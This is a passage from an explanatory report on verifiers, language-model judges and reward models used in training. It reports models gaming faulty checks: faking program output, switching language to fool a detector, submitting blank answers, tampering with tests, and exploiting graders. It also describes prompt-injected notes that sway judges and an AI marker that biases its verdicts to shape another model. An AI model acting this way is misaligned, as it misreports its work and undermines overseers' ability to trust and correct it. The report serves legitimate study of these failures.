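Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. When the verifier repeatedly rejected correct answers in one format, they learned to use another. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

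The false positives were worse because the models learned to produce them. When the verifier accepted near misses, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50. The groups of attempts then had no failures to compare with the passes, so the models stopped improving.

The two keywords had such different effects because each led the model to answer in a different style. A model that opened with "Certainly" went on to do the arithmetic, mostly correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. The verifier's reward for "python" therefore replaced a method that worked with one that produced wrong answers.

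To check this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether the attempts containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase associated with worse attempts made the model collapse. Rewarding one associated with better attempts usually made it level off early. Rare phrases associated with worse attempts tended to disappear during training and do no harm.

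The "python" result shows that the sign of J doesn't always decide the outcome. This verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 1 and J could never fall below zero. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, the worst outcome was no progress. But accuracy fell from about 20% to almost zero, because the verifier's errors depended on the style of the answer, which the equation leaves out.

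Measuring a verifier's error rate before training doesn't solve the problem. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, limiting it to those on one side of the correct answer. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the model to aim too high or too low. How reliably a trick earns a false pass matters more than the initial error rate. When "python" earned one only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it.

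### Faulty tests in real use

Errors that researchers plant may be easier to exploit than errors that occur naturally. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested naturally occurring errors and preregistered the main analyses. The original MBPP benchmark has about three tests per problem, and a later project added about 105 more. Zhang trained copies of a small Qwen coding model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with the added ones. Zhang did five runs with each set of tests and scored all the final models on the added tests.

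The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the added tests would have rejected, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Yet on new problems, the models trained with the weaker tests scored only 0.2 points lower than those trained with the stronger tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data.

The same wrong program passed every time, but these errors had no common trigger. A bug that the tests miss on one problem usually doesn't help on the next. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow after the first training steps. The model was already writing the same wrong programs before training, and Zhang found no sign that training taught it to look for gaps in the tests.

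A repeated error in the check seems to be most dangerous when one habit triggers it across many problems and the model can happen to find that habit during training. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for a few hundred steps, so the experiment can't rule out that a stronger model could find a habit that gets wrong answers past many sets of tests.

Zhang also found a way to locate the errors that takes little compute. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. This count predicted well which problems would later produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

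### Audits of mathematical verifiers

Verifiers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when rule-based verifiers accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

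*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests verifiers without needing people to judge which answers are correct. It rewrites answers known to be right in ways that can't change their value, so any rejection must be an error. The audit covers 307,420 verdicts from four verifier set-ups, which accepted between 54% and 95% of the equivalent answers. In the worst cases, the cause was often just spacing or punctuation. One set-up also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

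These differences affect training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a system called TinyV, which sends only the rejected answers to a small language model for a second check. The second check raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer.

A language model used as a verifier can recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as equal without a rule for it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that such verifiers are more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to game, so they can give high rewards that don't reflect what the trained model can do. A more accurate verifier may also bring little gain even if it isn't gamed. *Checking the Checkers* mentions one that classified answers far better than a standard rule-based verifier but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

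A verifier can be accurate on a fixed test set and still be easy to game, because the test set contains answers that people or models wrote while trying to solve the problem. Suppose one verifier wrongly rejects 5% of answers because of their format, and another makes only one kind of mistake, which is accepting blank answers. If one answer in a thousand is blank, the second verifier is 99.9% accurate on the test set. But a model in training tries many things, and once a blank answer earns a reward, the model will submit more of them.

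*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a language model graded the attempts. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers. In another experiment, 94% of the outputs eventually consisted of a stock opening phrase that the grader tended to accept.

Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version when they replaced real tests with a marker, a language model that predicted whether a program would pass. With a marker of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a marker of 4 billion, its best score was 0.704, and after that point the marker's scores kept rising while the model's real scores fell. Both markers accepted over 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. It isn't certain that this caused the difference,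 because there was only one run with each marker.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* verifiers before training, which means having a program generate many odd inputs to find ones the verifier wrongly accepts. This resembles what the model will do in training, so it tests resistance to gaming better than measuring accuracy on ordinary answers does.

### Passing without doing the task

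Rule induction is a good test of whether a model is solving a problem or only passing the check. The model sees labeled examples and has to state a general rule that explains the labels. A verifier can apply the rule to the examples and check whether it produces the right labels. But a model can also pass by listing each example's label instead of finding a general rule.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Helff and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR sometimes listed the examples they were given instead of finding a rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In one training run, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the quality of the rules stopped improving. Models that reasoned for longer took the shortcut more often. The researchers fixed the problem by also testing each rule on an equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of the original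 examples doesn't.

Some models can go further and alter the program that checks them. Whether they learn to do this depends partly on what they saw in training. In one experiment in the survey, two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through RLVR alone. Researchers then trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before applying RLVR. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of RLVR, and their real performance collapsed. Another model, Phi-4-mini, eventually tampered with its tests in 99.9% of attempts and actually solved only 1.2% of the problems.

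The strongest models cheat too. One audit tested 13 frontier models on tasks in which they used software tools and a script graded the result. The rates at which they exploited weaknesses in the grading ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Repairing the graders cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks, so the models could mostly do the work without cheating.

Formal proof reduces the opportunities for gaming but doesn't eliminate them, because the formal statement may be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five benchmarks that recorded 4,833 problems, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and statements that nobody could prove. A model trained on such a benchmark is rewarded for proving the trivial statements and can't earn the reward for the unprovable ones, however good it is.

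### Passing tests and working code

For software, the gap between passing the tests and doing the job is often large. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests AI systems on repairing faults in real open-source programs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an attacker model given repeated attempts could find a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled, and that a single attempt was enough for 18.4%. Zhang adds that the same audit covered 134 published results on the benchmark and found inflated pass rates on the tasks with weak tests.

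These figures show how many tasks have weak tests, so they don't mean that 28.5% of passing repairs are wrong. A model trying to fix the fault will usually produce fewer wrong repairs that pass than an attacker searching for them. But training a model with the tests as a reward makes it behave somewhat more like the attacker.

Better tests would help, but they are hard to write. When language models wrote stricter tests for these tasks, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct repair, so false negatives replaced the false positives. A procedure that ran each new test before accepting it did better, repairing 9 of 11 weak tasks for $3.60.

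Even a perfect set of tests checks only what a program does. Passing them is weak evidence that other people can read and maintain the program, so a project's maintainers could reasonably reject code that passes every test.

### Verdicts from a marker with aims of its own

These errors were all accidental or introduced by researchers. A powerful AI could also use its verdicts to shape another model, the danger raised in the previous section. It could mark almost every attempt correctly and wrongly pass only those with a feature it was trying to encourage. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that this could work even if the marker's false-positive rate was very low when training began, as long as the model being trained sometimes produced the feature on its own. Measuring the marker's accuracy on a sample of ordinary attempts would give users little warning.

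If users randomly flipped 20% of the AI's verdicts, each verdict would carry at most 0.28 bits of information, but a consistent bias could still affect training. Training can tolerate random errors because the effects of correct verdicts add up over many attempts, and the effects of a consistent bias would add up the same way.

Mixing in trusted verdicts helps more. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. With the errors that had made the models level off early, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten restored most of the lost performance. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, but using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented it.

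In most of these runs, however, the models kept producing the rewarded feature. They learned to combine it with correct answers, which satisfied both verifiers. Trusted correctness checks can therefore keep a model good at its task while an untrusted verifier teaches it another habit, because those checks don't penalise habits that leave the answer correct.

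## Language models as judges

Most tasks people give language models have no answer key or tests, and no simple program can check whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is sensible. For such work, developers often use another language model as a *judge* and act on its verdict.

### Three formats

A judge can rate one answer, compare two, or mark an answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the answer may or may not meet. The prompt contains the user's request, the answer or answers, instructions about what to value, and sometimes a reference answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) told every judge to put correctness first, then the request's explicit instructions, then helpfulness. Subramanian also told judges not to reward length or a confident tone, and to ignore any claims in the answers about grading.

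Subramanian's judges rated single answers from 1 (wrong, harmful or off the subject) to 6 (fully correct and complete). When comparing two answers, they returned the letter of the better one, A or B, and the probability that A was better. Subramanian gave each pair to the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the two probabilities. The rubric had six general yes/no criteria, such as whether the answer covered every part of the request, and three to six more that another model wrote for that request.

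The verdicts are short. A comparison gives at most one bit, a six-level rating 2.6 bits, and a rubric with ten yes/no criteria ten bits. A judge may also write an explanation, but the software that ranks models or filters data doesn't need it.

Rubrics mostly help weak judges. On a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows instructions, a rubric raised one weak judge's score from 64% to 81%. Of the five strongest judges Subramanian tried it on, only one improved significantly, and only on one benchmark.

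The rating scale matters a little too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and the average model, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. The type of task mattered far more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing but only 0.52 for open-ended chat answers.

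### Uses and cost

Developers use judges to compare models, supply rewards in training and filter machine-written training data, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). These jobs can require millions of verdicts, so the price of each one matters.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the cost and speed of judges in autumn 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using a little reasoning, cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgements and typically took 1.9 seconds per judgement. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that gives verdicts without writing any text, cost $0.044 per 1,000 and took 0.15 seconds.

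The research organisation RAND describes simple rubric-based judges as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders, on its page for the testing tool *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The arithmetic supports the claim about cost. If a person earns $20 an hour and takes two minutes per comparison, a thousand comparisons cost about $670, which is 55 times the price of GPT-6 and 15,000 times the price of Jev for the same work. Expert graders would cost more.

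### Reasoning before the verdict

Some judges use a lot of computation to reach a yes/no verdict, writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *Decision models* such as Jev instead calculate a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass. TypeSafe introduced this category in September 2026.

Subramanian compared 14 decision models with ordinary language models that judged with or without reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of some of them on three benchmarks. The judge must pick the objectively correct answer of two in JudgeBench, the one of two that follows the instructions better in LLMBar, and the best of four in RewardBench 2.

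| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |

A model small enough to run on a laptop roughly matched GPT-5.6 when the small model used reasoning and GPT-5.6 did not. But the small model took about two minutes per judgement, while a decision model of the same size took 0.7 seconds.

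Reasoning helps most when the judge has to work something out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same small models as judges with reasoning on and off. The large gains were in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning added little and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because it led the judge to consider something irrelevant. Jev's results fit this pattern. Li, Miao and colleagues found that Jev scored within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and whether a given text supports an answer, but 7 to 28 points lower on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

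A cheap judge can decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a more expensive one. In one test by Li and colleagues, Jev's verdict was final when its confidence was high, and the other 31% of pairs went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of harder problems, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

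Another way to save money is to do the reasoning only once per question. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer to each question, then asked the decision models whether each candidate's final answer agreed with it. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82% to 91%. In finding a correct answer among 16, Jev with a reference succeeded 90.8% of the time at half a cent per question, compared with 91.2% at eight cents for GPT-5.6 reasoning about all 16. This saves money when all 16 answers need grading, as in training, but someone who only wants an answer can use the reference itself.

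GPT-5.6 and the small Qwen model both returned only a verdict and a probability, no matter how long they had reasoned. Limiting an oracle's output therefore doesn't require limiting how long it reasons, and the reasoning can account for much of a verdict's value. However, users can't check reasoning they don't see.

### Why raw agreement misleads

People usually test a judge by how often it agrees with human raters, but two raters can agree often by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each call 80% of answers good. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "good" 64% of the time and both would say "bad" 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of answers. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room the judge fills:

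κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the judge and the person actually agree on 85% of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53. A judge that called every answer good would agree with the person 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the mix of good and bad answers. The same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if each rater calls half the answers good. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. That average doesn't depend on the mix. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index from the previous section.

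Correlation can also mislead. A judge that always scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but may never give the same score.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges so far. In March and April 2026, the researchers collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models made by nine companies. They used JudgeBench, the original RewardBench (pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer) and MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons of chat answers with verdicts from human experts. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the results may understate what the best judges could do.

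On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than the agreement rate for every judge, including the newest.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. The experts could choose A, B or a tie. If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for most of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If so, the low kappas largely reflect disagreement between judges and experts about when two answers are equally good, which matters less to someone who only wants to know which answer won. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was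 about 10 points and the best judge had a kappa of 0.90.

The rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and next to last on JudgeBench. The largest shift was 14 places according to the abstract, but 15 according to the full table of ranks. Part of this is noise, since the 21 judges were so close together on MT-Bench that a tiny difference in kappa could move one several places. The benchmarks also test different skills, because MT-Bench measures how well a judge picks the answer people prefer and JudgeBench how well it picks the correct one. A judge can be much better at one than the other. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came near the top on all three benchmarks.

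### Position, length and other biases

A judge can be very consistent and still be biased. When Norman and colleagues gave Qwen 3 8B the same comparisons several times, its verdicts were almost identical, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it also had the worst *position bias* of the 21 judges, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the order. A judge without this bias would choose each position half the time when it sees every pair in both orders, but Qwen chose one position 69% of the time. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 4% and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

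Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders reveals this bias, but doubles the number of queries. It also identifies the doubtful cases. When Li, Miao and colleagues swapped the answers, Jev changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or higher on only three of those.

The evidence conflicts on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and which answer was longer (about 0.01 at most). But RM-Bench controls for content by pairing right and wrong answers written in different styles. On this benchmark, Subramanian found that judges without reasoning were less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate, by 11 points for GPT-5.6 and 13 to 33 points for the decision models. The RM-Bench result is more informative, because in ordinary pairs, differences in quality can hide a length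 bias. The gap vanished for Jev when it had a reference answer.

Tone had a larger effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad, ordinary language models kept only 9% to 42% of their verdicts. Two of the judges tested, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, also checked whether each rewrite kept the original substance, and leaving out the rewrites that failed barely changed the result. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts, even for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

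An answer can also include text meant to sway the judge. Subramanian took wrong answers and added a note that someone had verified them and that they deserved to win. The note reversed at most about 2% of the correct verdicts from the large language models, 77% of those from Qwen3.5-4B, and between 0% and 49% of those from the decision models. It reversed 23% of Jev's, although Jev was the best of all the judges at estimating its own chance of being right.

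*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It is harder to measure because a model's own answers may be better. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared judges with a program that scored the same output. They saw signs of self-preference when GPT-5.4 judged its own work, but only on one of four measures. The apparent self-preference on that measure was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 in the other cases. They found this after the fact and don't rule out other explanations. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company.

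### Results with and without a reference answer

Language models seem to judge best when they only need to compare an answer with a reference. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three human experts mark 1,994 answers against references. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80. Twenty-seven models reached the top tier, meaning they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or slightly better. A stricter cut-off would have admitted 18 models and a looser one 33. Size mattered little, and the top tier included a model with only 12 billion parameters.

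Without a reference, the judge has to work out what a good answer would be. In AgentJudgeBench, models planned which software tools to call, and in what order, to carry out a request. Six judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four features, such as whether it chose the right tools. Verma and colleagues measured how close these marks came to a program's scores for the same plans. Identical marks would get 100%, and a judge whose marks were unrelated to the program's would be expected to get 50%.

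On hard requests without a reference, all six judges averaged between 77% and 82%, though they ranged from small open models to some of the largest available. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling. Individual results varied more, from 69% to 85%, depending on whose plans the judges marked. Combined, the six judges scored 79.5%, about the same as the best single judge, so they must often have made the same mistakes.

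Some of the ceiling came from the test. The prompt told judges to give full marks by default. Changing the default to 0.5 raised the average by four to six points on plans from the two weakest models, but by no more than one point on the others. The hard requests were also deliberately vague, yet the program compared each plan with one fixed sequence of calls, so a judge could lose points for correctly accepting a sensible alternative.

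This may also be why the reference didn't always help. It lowered GPT-5.4's results by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, mostly because the models penalised plans that reached the same result in a different order. On hard requests, Gemini did equally well with a reference from an unrelated task, so the right one can't have helped it much.

RAND's tool tests whether judges can handle small changes to an answer, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or an edit that reverses its meaning. Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges, and none was reliable on every benchmark. The judges averaged 60% to 79% on two sets of yes/no safety verdicts but 37% to 53% when scoring school essays from 1 to 6. Part of that difference is expected, because six possible scores leave more ways to be wrong than two.

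The paper concludes that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording, but the evidence is weak. Each test used only 10 to 16 samples, and one of the safety benchmarks showed the opposite. On the essays, the judges averaged just 37.5% when the tool resubmitted the text unchanged, so layout changes can't have caused most of the failures.

### Correcting a judge's average

A judge with known errors can still give a good estimate of how often a model succeeds. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 70%. People then mark a random sample of 200 of those answers and pass 64%, while the judge passed 72% of the same sample. The judge is about 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 62%.

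The correction removes the bias, but its precision still depends mainly on the 200 human labels. If the judge and the people disagree on 16% of the answers, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 290 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts save about 90.

A better version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the best weighting multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². Here ρ² is 0.42, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as about 340 human labels alone.

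The correction also matters for comparing models. If the judge has the same error rates for every model, then

share passed by the judge = false-positive rate + J × true share.

In the example J is about 0.6, so two models that really differ by 10 points appear to differ by about 6. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. This matters because a judge may be more lenient towards a fluent model than a clumsy one, and a correction based on the clumsy model's answers would then be wrong for the fluent one.

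"LLM as judge won't beat twice the data" (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge fails every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are failing correct ones. Wrong answers and the judge's mistakes each make up 10% of the total, so only half the answers it fails are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which means that 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 360 human labels alone. As both accuracies approach 100%, ρ² approaches one half and the equivalent number of labels approaches 400. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were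 smaller still.

### When the judged model is stronger than the judge

A new model may be better than every judge available to evaluate it. A judge that can't solve a problem has to rely on signs of quality such as fluency, detail and confidence, which a strong model's wrong answers usually have too. A reference answer would help if someone can write one.

AgentJudgeBench offers a little evidence about this. On hard requests without a reference, an open model with 20 billion parameters judged GPT-5.4's plans almost as well as GPT-5.4 itself did (79.5% against 79.8%), so using a weaker judge apparently made little difference there. But on easy requests, all six judges matched the program less closely on GPT-5.4's plans (85.2% to 87.3%) than on those of the older Llama 3.3 70B (94.5% to 95.7%). The judges may have missed subtler mistakes, or GPT-5.4 may have found good plans that the program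 didn't recognise.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model can learn to fool even a stronger judge by training against that judge's scores.

A low-bandwidth oracle that judged the work of people or weaker models would have the advantage of being more capable than they are, but this would make it hard for its users to measure how good it was. If human raters are right 90% of the time, a perfect judge of yes/no questions will agree with them only 90% of the time, while a judge that shares all their mistakes will always agree with them. Agreement with people can therefore show at most that a judge is about as good as they are.

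## Reward models and rubric scores where no check exists

For tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice, a score from another model is often the only practical reward for every attempt in training. Developers usually get this score by training a *reward model* on preferences between answers, or by giving a judge model a rubric and taking the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

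### From preferences to a score

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use it in this form. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

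e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 8.17/(8.17 + 2.72), or 75%. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely. If the person chose A, the scores move slightly further apart, but if they chose B, the scores move three times as far towards each other, because the model had given that choice only a 25% chance. When three-quarters of people choose A, these changes cancel out at a difference of 1.1.

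Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same 75%. A single score therefore means little unless you compare it with the scores of other answers to the same request.

The difference also measures how many people prefer an answer, which can be a poor guide to how much better it is. Suppose 99% of people prefer an answer without an obvious typo, but only 60% prefer an answer with a safe dose to one with a dangerous dose, because many don't notice the danger. The formula gives a difference of 4.6 for the typo and 0.4 for the dose. Training on these scores would penalize the typo much more than the dangerous dose.

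One widely downloaded reward model was trained on 80,000 pairs of answers, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). At one bit per pair, the choices between those answers contain at most 10 kilobytes of information, but the model can score any number of new answers.

When developers use the scores as a reward in training, the usual goal is to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model.

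Here λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/λ). If A scores 1.1 higher than B and λ = 0.5, those odds rise about ninefold. A smaller λ lets the scores change the model more, which can improve it or make it worse.

### How well reward models rank answers

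RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 requests in six areas. About 70% are previously unused requests that people sent to chatbots. In five of the areas, the reward model scores four answers to each request, only one of which is acceptable, and succeeds if it gives that one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth area, "ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

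The table shows results for the paper's best reward model, a much larger reward model, and an ordinary language model acting as a judge.

| Area | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | INF-ORM (70 billion) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 41.9 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 69.9 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.4 | 88.1 |
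| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 86.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

The reward models did worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A program can check most of these exactly, so developers don't need a reward model for those.

INF-ORM scored 95.0 on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. Some of its fall to 76.5 comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that is right on 95% of pairs would beat all three 86% of the time (0.95³) if its mistakes were independent. On that assumption, the change in format accounts for about half of the fall, and harder questions for the rest.

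The highest RewardBench 2 score in this and the previous section is 87.8%, which Subramanian reported for GPT-5.6 with reasoning in autumn 2026. Dedicated reward models haven't clearly improved since 2025. The best one trained for *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scored 74.4. The data and training method evidently matter a great deal. That paper's reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored only 53.2, while Skywork's, built on the same model, scored 78.4 in Malik and colleagues' tests.

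Reward models have become much harder to mislead with style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a comparison on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more impressive style. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters was right 42.1% of the time, worse than chance, while a newer one with 8 billion was right 93.5% of the time.

Individual taste is harder to score. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers in which only one suits the particular user. The best result in any subject area was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash. But in the main test the reward models had no information about the user, so they could succeed only when the user's preferences were fairly typical or the preferred answer was better in general. Human raters did find the preferred answers somewhat better in general, for example 4.97 against 4.30 out of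 5 for helpfulness on questions about society. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a reward model could do with information about the user.

### Selection results are easier to predict than training results

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores are more useful. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so a benchmark that takes little compute can help developers choose a reward model for selecting answers.

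That correlation may be lower among good reward models, because including very bad ones makes a high correlation easier to get. Most of the seven benchmarks also have answers that a program can check, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about tasks where nobody can check the result, which are the main reason to have a reward model.

Training results were much harder to predict. The researchers trained one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave about equally good results.

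The largest losses came from a mismatch between the reward model and the main model being trained. Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly helped because they were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than a Tulu model, a small difference since both families descend from the same Llama base model. Training the reward model and the main model on different requests also hurt, though less.

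The benchmark predicted the results well in the selection test, where the same Tulu model wrote the answers. So the mismatched reward models could probably rank Tulu's ordinary answers, and something went wrong once training began to use their scores.

Training Tulu directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raised its average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.3. The best version trained with a well-matched reward model scored only slightly higher, so turning the preferences into a score added little. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because the researchers reported the best of several settings and stopping points.

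### The spread of the scores

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training speed also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a bad, a fair or a good answer. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Another gives them 0.1, 0.0 and 0.9, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but it clearly separates the good answer from the others. The variance of its scores is about 2,400 times that of the first model's.

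Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. Other things being equal, the minimum time is about 13 times longer with the reward model that gets every pair right. In the extreme case, all-fail groups in pass-or-fail training have zero variance, so the model learns nothing from them.

According to one theorem, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. This is possible because accuracy counts all pairs equally. A reward model could score one excellent answer far above the rest and rank the other answers in reverse order. Its accuracy would be close to zero, but training would still move towards the excellent answer.

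The variance also depends on which model writes the answers. A reward model may clearly separate a weak model's good and bad answers but give nearly the same score to everything a strong model writes. This could explain some of the mismatch Malik and colleagues found, and it means no benchmark can identify the best reward model for every purpose.

The theorems about accuracy assume a simplified model in which training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. GRPO, the usual training algorithm, also divides by the spread of scores within each group, which should cancel out any uniform shrinking of those scores. Razin and colleagues still report that their conclusions held in experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some with GRPO.

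### Over-optimisation

Even an accurate reward model with well-spread scores can do harm if training relies on it for too long. The *proxy score* is the score that training raises, and the *gold score* is a more trusted score used to check it. In *over-optimisation*, both scores rise at first, then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

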